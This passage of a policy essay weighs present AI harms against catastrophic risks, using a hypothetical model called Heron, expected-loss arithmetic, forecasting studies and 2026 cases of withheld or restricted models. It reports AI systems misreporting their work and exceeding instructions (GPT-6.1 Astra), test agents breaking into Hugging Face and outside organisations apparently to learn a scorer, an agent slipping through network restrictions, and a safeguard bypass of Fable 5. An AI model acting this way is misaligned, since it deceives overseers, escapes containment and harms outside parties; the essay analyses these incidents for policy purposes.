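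Employees may know about either kind of problem long before an auditor arrives. Legislators don't have to predict which serious dangers will arise to bar companies from punishing people who report them. California's frontier law protects staff responsible for handling major safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer at Heron's developer who reported that the photo editor would undress children would have to rely on other laws for protection. Legislators could extend the protection to reports of any serious harm without weakening it for people who report a pathogen risk.

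### Where a choice remains

Some of the work on Heron would help with both concerns. A tester who finds a way around the model's refusals on nerve agents can try the same method on the photo editor, and a fix for one may help with the other. But a virologist and an employment lawyer can't do each other's work. If Heron's developer has three weeks left and can pay only one more salary, it has to choose between them. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars should obviously hire both, but a small developer may not be able to.

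Governments face the same choice with larger sums. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI and £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A month earlier, Parliament's human rights committee had reported that existing regulators, including those for equality and data protection, were short of money. Ministers may not have taken any money from those regulators to pay for the institute. But the £120 million could have paid for many investigations into biased software, and the government chose to spend it on the institute instead.

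In other cases a safeguard against one harm directly causes another. To catch people trying to make weapons, Heron's developer might monitor conversations for repeated questions about dangerous biology, as Casper recommends. The company or its software would then read what millions of people tell the chatbot about their health, marriages and politics. The company could keep fewer records and limit who sees them, but either step would make it somewhat easier for a patient attacker to escape notice.

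Publishing Heron's weights presents a similar conflict. Outside researchers do much of the most detailed bias testing, and they can test a model more thoroughly if they can download it. A university in Nairobi could examine how Heron treats Swahili speakers without asking an American company for permission. But anyone who downloaded the model could also remove its refusals. Supervised access for chosen researchers would be a reasonable compromise, although the company would then decide who can scrutinize its model.

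Campaigners have to decide whether to put both concerns into one bill. Some safety advocates think the distraction claim is backwards, because Republicans who might have supported tests for pathogens came to distrust the word "safety" when they associated it with rules about bias and misinformation. Lutnick's complaint about censorship, in the statement that removed "safety" from the American institute's name, gives this view some support. A sponsor who dropped discrimination from a bill might win enough votes to get Heron tested for pathogens a year sooner, but job applicants would have to wait for another bill.

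## How to weigh a small chance of disaster against likely harm

Even people who agree that outsiders should inspect Heron have to decide whether the inspection is worth delaying the launch. The usual method is to compare expected losses, each being the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability.

### The break-even point of a 30-day hold

Suppose officials are deciding whether to hold Heron back for 30 days so testers can finish their work. The hold would cost the developer and its customers $500 million (C). It would avert $100 million of likely harm (h), mostly fraud, by giving the developer time to fix the voice-cloning feature. It would also lower the chance of a disaster that would cost L. These figures are invented.

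The hold is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of disaster, multiplied by L, exceeds the remaining cost (C − h) of $400 million. The break-even reduction is therefore (C − h)/L.

| Loss if the disaster happens (L) | Break-even reduction in its probability | Holds needed, on average, to prevent one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 40 percentage points | 2.5 |
| $100 billion | 0.4 points | 250 |
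| $1 trillion | 0.04 points | 2,500 |

California's law treats damage as catastrophic once it reaches $1 billion. The hold would need a 40% chance of preventing a disaster of that size to justify its cost, far more than any test is likely to achieve. For a trillion-dollar disaster, a 0.04% chance would be enough.

The formula uses the reduction in risk from holding Heron, not Heron's total risk. Suppose Heron has a 1% chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster, testers would find the problem half the time, and the developer's fix would work in 80% of those cases. The hold would lower the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points and just break even. If another model had a 10% chance of contributing to the same disaster but no test could detect the problem, a month's hold would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. A hold also achieves little if criminals can already download an equally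 capable model.

Likely harm can also decide the matter. If the hold averted $500 million of fraud, it would pay for itself, and officials could order it without taking a view on pathogens. But h is easy to underestimate because harms such as a schoolgirl's humiliation, unlike stolen money, have no agreed price and tend to be counted as zero.

The result can also depend on who does the calculation. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing those risks. A developer doing the calculation for itself would count its own lost sales in full but could leave out most of L, because other people would bear it.

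### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues published their survey in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

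For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions before late 2030, and once assuming that governments and organisations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

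With such precautions, the average chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 21.0% to 12% for AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks. All 24 risks still stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Those five included environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, which tests for weapons would not address.

Surprisingly, no risk fell below 5%. The financial threshold explains some of this, because fraud or unemployment could plausibly cost $100 billion without coming close to ending civilisation. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may also hesitate to leave one nearly empty. The forecasting tournaments, whose estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, used a stricter definition of catastrophe and involved different people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters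 with good records do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer a survey about risk.

Officials can't use the 21.5% in the calculation for Heron, because it covers every AI system in the world for five years. The fall of 9.5 points is more relevant because it is a reduction in risk, but it comes from a whole set of precautions. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those precautions vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask how much any single measure would contribute. If holding Heron for 30 days accounted for a hundredth of the fall, it would lower the risk by about 0.1 points. The hold would then be worthwhile if the disaster would cost $1 trillion, but not if it would cost $100 billion.

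The size of the loss is equally unclear. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies. At that rate, a million deaths would amount to a loss of $10 trillion. That is a hundred times the financial threshold Saeri and colleagues set for a catastrophe, yet both losses would count as catastrophic. Adding the 24 probabilities would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap. A biological weapon made with AI's help, for example, could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that overall chance.

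### Forecasts of an epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if developers also added safeguards and governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

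Together, these precautions reduce the risk by 1.1 percentage points. At $10 million a life, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would cost $1 trillion, so the reduction is worth at least $11 billion a year. The hold on Heron would break even if it provided a little under 4% of that reduction for a single year. That seems possible if Heron is the first model with these abilities, but unlikely if it is the tenth. The 0.4% figure also reflects both safeguards on models and the screening of DNA orders. If screening accounts for most of the reduction, holding Heron back adds little.

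GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate expected losses from test results, using historical cases and expert judgment. If AI increased the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

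GovAI's increase in probability is similar to the one in the institute's survey. But its expected loss is much larger, because 12,000 expected deaths from an increase of 0.85 percentage points implies an average epidemic of about 1.4 million deaths, while the $1 trillion above is the cost of the smallest epidemic that the institute's question covered. Neither calculation shows how many graduates Heron would help.

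### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of things like AI test scores but reject forecasts of human extinction as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic. An insurer can predict car crashes from the records of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, though nobody has seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. There is no comparable theory of how AI will progress or how governments will respond to it.

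That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a tournament that began in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median estimate among forecasting specialists was 0.38%.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimate of a rare disaster is accurate. If two forecasters knew the true odds of everything, but one never gave a figure below 1%, that one would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring method, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to show which of the two was better. They also suspect that forecasts of AI risk err towards alarm, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it.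 They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation based on more than a guess, and they want policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

This is a strong argument against justifying a ban with a 10% chance of extinction. It is weaker against a 30-day hold, because officials can justify one by the risk of an epidemic or a cyberattack. Both have happened before, so forecasters have some records to use. The biological study also gives a reason to doubt that forecasters always exaggerate. Its median respondent did not expect language models to match the virologists until after 2030, but when the researchers checked, models already had. However, that forecast was about an ability, and people can underestimate what models can do while overestimating the deaths that will follow.

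One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, whereas Price puts it on whoever would set the risk aside. Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom.

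Officials' decisions imply a probability even if they refuse to name one. If they let Heron launch on schedule when a disaster would cost $100 billion, they are acting as if the hold would reduce the probability of that disaster by less than 0.4 percentage points. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein agrees that people's choices imply odds, but he notes that his two Labradors' choices around cars and strange noises do too, which doesn't mean the dogs know the real odds.

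In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends asking experts for separate estimates of how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they don't know. Similarly, someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, knows that at least one side has a star and that as many as four could. An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, or might have 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance.

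This distinction would help Heron's testers. Where experts are mostly ignorant, a good test could change their estimate a lot, which makes it more valuable. But officials can't tell from Lohn's numbers how much ignorance justifies a delay.

### Rules for when nobody knows the odds

Sometimes officials know only the range within which a figure lies. *‘We simply do not know’* gives the example of a use of AI that costs society $500 million and brings benefits worth between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake at any figure in that range. Similarly, suppose experts agreed that holding Heron would reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by between 0.05 and 0.5 points. Officials could order the hold without agreeing on a single estimate, because even the lowest figure is above the break-even point of 0.04. If the range began at 0.01, they would need another way to decide.

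One possible rule is maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first, the player either wins $100 or gets shot, and in the second, the player either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. A player who knew nothing about the odds would be wise to choose the second. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to this rule.

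Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. He makes an exception when a worst case is likely enough or bad enough to justify the cost of removing it, but expected-loss reasoning gives the same answer there. Maximin offers guidance beyond expected-loss reasoning when very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, or when nobody can assign probabilities at all.

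Even without probabilities, Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst case does not cause extremely large losses. A month's delay could meet these conditions. A permanent ban on models like Heron probably could not, because it would give up large gains in health and income. Sunstein also warns that new technologies may bring "miracles", which officials overlook if they think only about disasters.

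He describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious harms that are up to 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on preventing the catastrophes and leave nothing for the likely harms. Heron's developer would likewise have no testers left for likely harms if it assigned all twelve to pathogens.

Officials who apply maximin literally also can't use it to decide whether to hold a model for testing. Holding Heron for 30 days would make a pandemic less likely but not impossible, so the worst case is a pandemic with or without the hold. Comparing only worst cases therefore gives no reason to prefer either option. Withholding Heron forever wouldn't remove the worst case either, if other developers can build similar models. People who cite maximin in support of testing usually mean that reducing the chance of a terrible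 event is worth some sacrifice, but they still have to ask how much testing would reduce it.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responds to uncertainty differently. Its *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* recommends rules for specific uses of AI and ways to redress harm after it occurs. That approach works much better for a biased hiring tool, whose victims can receive compensation, than for an epidemic.

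### Disasters with no obvious maximum

The break-even calculation needs a figure for L, but nobody knows how large an AI disaster could be. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) examines the same problem for global warming. It focuses on the "tail" of extreme outcomes and how quickly their probability falls as they get worse.

A $1 billion disaster with a 1% chance of happening has an expected loss of $10 million. If a disaster ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, its expected loss is only $1 million, and officials can mostly ignore the largest disasters. But if it is only five times less likely, its expected loss is $20 million. If this pattern continues, the expected loss doubles with every further tenfold increase in size, so the largest disasters dominate the total and the distribution is said to have a "fat tail".

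Weitzman showed that fat tails are hard to rule out for dangers beyond past experience, because ordinary data contain little information about extremes. He estimated, very roughly, that if governments strengthened climate policy only gradually, the world had about a 5% chance of warming by more than 10°C within about two centuries. Nordhaus explains that, in the extreme case, a fat tail and unlimited exposure to loss make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman avoided infinity by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the results then depend heavily on that value.

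An infinite expected loss wouldn't help us decide about Heron, because it would be infinite with or without the hold. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* objects that Weitzman's theorem would apply to so many dangers that people would be paralysed by anxiety. It adds that society could notice rapid warming and change course. Changing course would be much harder with a contagious virus. Weitzman's evidence concerns the climate, and losses from AI may not follow the same pattern. His argument is still a good reason not to assume that L is $100 billion just because a survey used that figure as its threshold.

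### Economic models of AI risk

Jones counts only people alive today, which avoids the question of how bad extinction would be for future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

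Jones models a society deciding how much to spend on reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best ratio of this spending to consumption is the product of three factors: how effectively spending lowers the risk, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones first cautiously assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives spending of 1.8% of consumption, or just under 1.8% of GDP.

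In his fuller baseline calculation, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. In most of the cases he tried, it was at least 1%, or about $850 a year for each American. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks without relying on the interests of future generations.

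These large numbers depend on the assumption that spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes that precautions could remove half of the extinction risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He varies both figures widely and finds that the best amount to spend can be zero if the risk is low and spending is ineffective. His analysis also leaves out fraud, discrimination and every other harm short of extinction. It is therefore a better argument for funding research into which tests work than for holding back any particular AI model.

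In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an essay that extends this model, adds the possibilities that society could pause deployment to work on safety and that the economy could grow without advanced AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because a society has less reason to gamble if it can have most of the benefits a little later.

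According to Jones, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2024 that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are irreversible. A society that waits can still adopt the technology later. This is a stronger reason to delay publishing Heron's weights than to delay launching its chatbot, because the developer can switch the chatbot off.

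### Pricing AI disasters as insurers price terrorism

Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors want to copy for AI the insurance exercise held every year under the US Treasury's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Officials describe an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers calculate what they and the government would have to pay. All relevant insurers except the smallest must take part. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the calculated losses exceeded $240 billion.

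In an AI version, insurers could estimate the losses if criminals used a model like Heron to shut down hospitals across the country. If they estimated $240 billion, the 30-day hold would break even at a reduction of about 0.17 points. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, so a similar exercise for AI would be cheap compared with delaying even one important model.

The exercise would give officials a better figure for L, but it wouldn't tell them how much the hold would reduce the risk. Insurers might also underestimate some disasters, because their expertise is in claims and many losses in a pandemic would never lead to a claim. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that AI disasters may be harder to predict than terrorist attacks, and that one AI disaster could set off others. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can list all the relevant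 events. It proposes that experts repeatedly invent plausible catastrophes and assign losses and probabilities to them. The experts could still miss the disaster that eventually happens, but by working through a scenario about hospitals they might at least find out which ones have no backup systems.

Estimating a loss is also easier than insuring it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, points out that a single flaw discovered with AI could affect thousands of organisations at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers not making a claim each year, so FDD (2026) doubts that private companies can handle such losses alone. Under the terrorism insurance programme, the government pays most losses above a certain level. If it did the same for AI, taxpayers would have a direct financial interest in how well developers test their models.

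Insurers also know too little about ordinary AI failures. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system for reporting aviation safety problems, to record how often losses occur and how large they are. If the database included fraud, officials deciding whether to hold back a model like Heron could use real cases to estimate the likely harm.

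## What testing and restricting models has achieved and what it has cost

Companies have been restricting models since 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released increasingly large versions over the next nine months and published the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published a similar model in August.

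When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Reddit commenters brought up GPT-2 while discussing whether the warning was hype, according to InfoQ (2026). The lack of GPT-2 misuse in 2019 gives that suspicion some support, but it could also mean that OpenAI's gradual release worked.

### What tests of Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. The general-purpose model broadly outperformed the company's two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

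UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, confirmed part of this in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It first used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The institute then tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

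Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated attack was easier than most real ones because the model started with access to the network, no one was defending against it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulated network was probably more like a small clinic's than a large bank's.

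The April version failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, and it finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. Heron's developer could similarly have one version tested and release a more capable one under the same name a few weeks later, so testers need to examine the version that people will use.

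### Who got access and who doubted the danger

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain widely used software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). On 2 June it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

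The developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, but the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find 271 flaws, but an elite human researcher could have found every one it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

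Mozilla's remark is less reassuring than it sounds, because few attackers can employ one elite researcher, let alone enough to find 271 flaws in one browser. Schneier's objection is partly right, because although UK AISI found that Mythos Preview clearly improved on Anthropic's earlier models, by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. There is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous, but weaker evidence that it was uniquely dangerous.

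### What defenders did with it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, and fixed them all in a single release.

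Some of this work also helped prevent ordinary fraud. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, that would have let a criminal set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview out of concern about large-scale hacking, but the people it helped in these two cases were mostly at risk of having money stolen.

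Flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, took far longer to fix. Coopersmith (2026) recorded at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Anthropic's (2026) updated dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 known patches by 2 November. The share of reported flaws known to be patched rose from 6% to 12% in more than five months.

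These figures probably understate the repairs, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. They also overstate the number of real problems, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, and some of those may be false alarms. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the programme's records after nearly five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches at the time, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Garrity still considers such models very useful for finding flaws.

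Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of worthless AI-generated reports, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers. If Heron were very good at finding flaws, its developer would need to help pay for repairs as well as choose who received early access.

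None of these numbers shows how many attacks the restriction prevented. That depends on what criminals would have done if Anthropic had released the model in April.

### Three later decisions

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on its own initiative. The table compares that decision with three others.

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Main reason | What most users went without |
|---|---|---|---|
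| Mythos Preview withheld, April | Anthropic | Hacking ability, without strong enough safeguards | The whole model |
| Claude Fable 5 suspended, June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners; Anthropic shut out everyone | A reported way around its safeguards | The whole model, for 19 days |
| GPT-6 Astra limited, September | OpenAI | Hacking ability | Advanced hacking functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | OpenAI | It misreported its work and exceeded its instructions | A planned upgrade |

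On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had to comply at once and had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

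Officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

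Nearly all of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the order look mistaken. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company also had a poor relationship with the government, having refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials may have had concerns they did not share. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension gave almost no protection against the technique in the Amazon report, because an attacker could have used another model.

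The dispute over Fable 5 arose even though the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards before release. Nobody had agreed how serious a bypass had to be before the government could take a product off the market. Anthropic says that if any narrow bypass were enough, no company could release a new frontier model.

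Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Officials might disagree, but under such a system they would at least have to say which score they disputed.

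OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under its own rules. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At that level, the company's rules require safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release.

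Astra scored 100% on an existing test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, and the release began two days later. A small group of testers received the advanced hacking functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders.

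The public got Astra's other abilities less than a month after the first warning. This restriction deprived the public of much less than withholding all of Mythos Preview did, but it depends on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's test set to trick it into helping with hacking, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Filters and monitoring have to catch the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse.

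OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it announced that it had shelved the model. In some internal tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It was also better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle but still stays within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

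A filter on hacking requests would not have fixed this, because a model can misreport any kind of work. An accountant might lose records that the model claimed to have saved, and a laboratory might think an experiment had stopped when it hadn't. People who prioritise present harms and people who prioritise catastrophic risks therefore both have a reason to support the decision to scrap the launch. But outsiders can't judge how close that decision was, because the press reports don't name the two safety tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

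### Harm during testing

Release restrictions cannot prevent harm that happens while a company is still testing a model. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym entered Hugging Face's systems. They also broke into outside accounts. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

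Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so both its isolation and its monitoring had failed. OpenAI later calculated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the models were more dangerous in the test, without those safeguards, than they would have been in public use.

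Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. None of these breaches was public in June, when the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 over a bypass that, according to Anthropic, had led to no known harm.

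OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It kept a larger training run on hold until 28 August. It also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. In September, another of its agents used a gap in the company's network restrictions to send questions to a public chatbot.

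Testing is still worthwhile despite these incidents, because a company that never tested Heron's hacking skills would learn about them from its customers. But the testing needs rules. Before anyone turns off Heron's safeguards, an independent engineer could check that the test network has no route to the internet. The developer could also give someone outside the testing team authority to shut down the agents, and promise to warn any organisation the agents reach. All of this would be far less burdensome than withholding Heron from the public.

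### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests of biological risk are slower than tests of hacking, and their results are harder to interpret. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus. About half could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

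Each group had about 76 people, and four succeeded with AI compared with five without it. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks. But the trial was too small to rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate.

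The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Accelerationists can cite the final result and safety advocates the individual tasks, but neither shows how much Heron would help, because Heron is newer than the models in the trial. The participants were also beginners, so the trial can't show how much AI would help a graduate student who already knows how to grow cells but has never assembled a virus.

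A larger trial would be expensive, and its models might be out of date before the results came out, but it could still be worth the money. If officials learned that AI helps novices very little, they could relax restrictions that inconvenience biologists. They would have a much stronger case for tightening those restrictions if it turned out to help a great deal. Researchers could get answers sooner by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready, and repeating the same tasks whenever a much stronger model appeared.

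### Harms that appear mainly in use

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Even if a model behaved the same way in testing as in use, testers would still miss harms that depend on who uses it and how.

To test for dependence, for example, Heron's developer could give the chatbot to several hundred adult volunteers for two months and compare them with people who did not have it. The trial would be worth running, but it would reveal little about children, and no responsible researcher would recruit the loneliest fifteen-year-olds to find out whether a product harms them. The chatbot will also change after the trial, for instance when the developer gives it a more natural voice or lets it remember old conversations.

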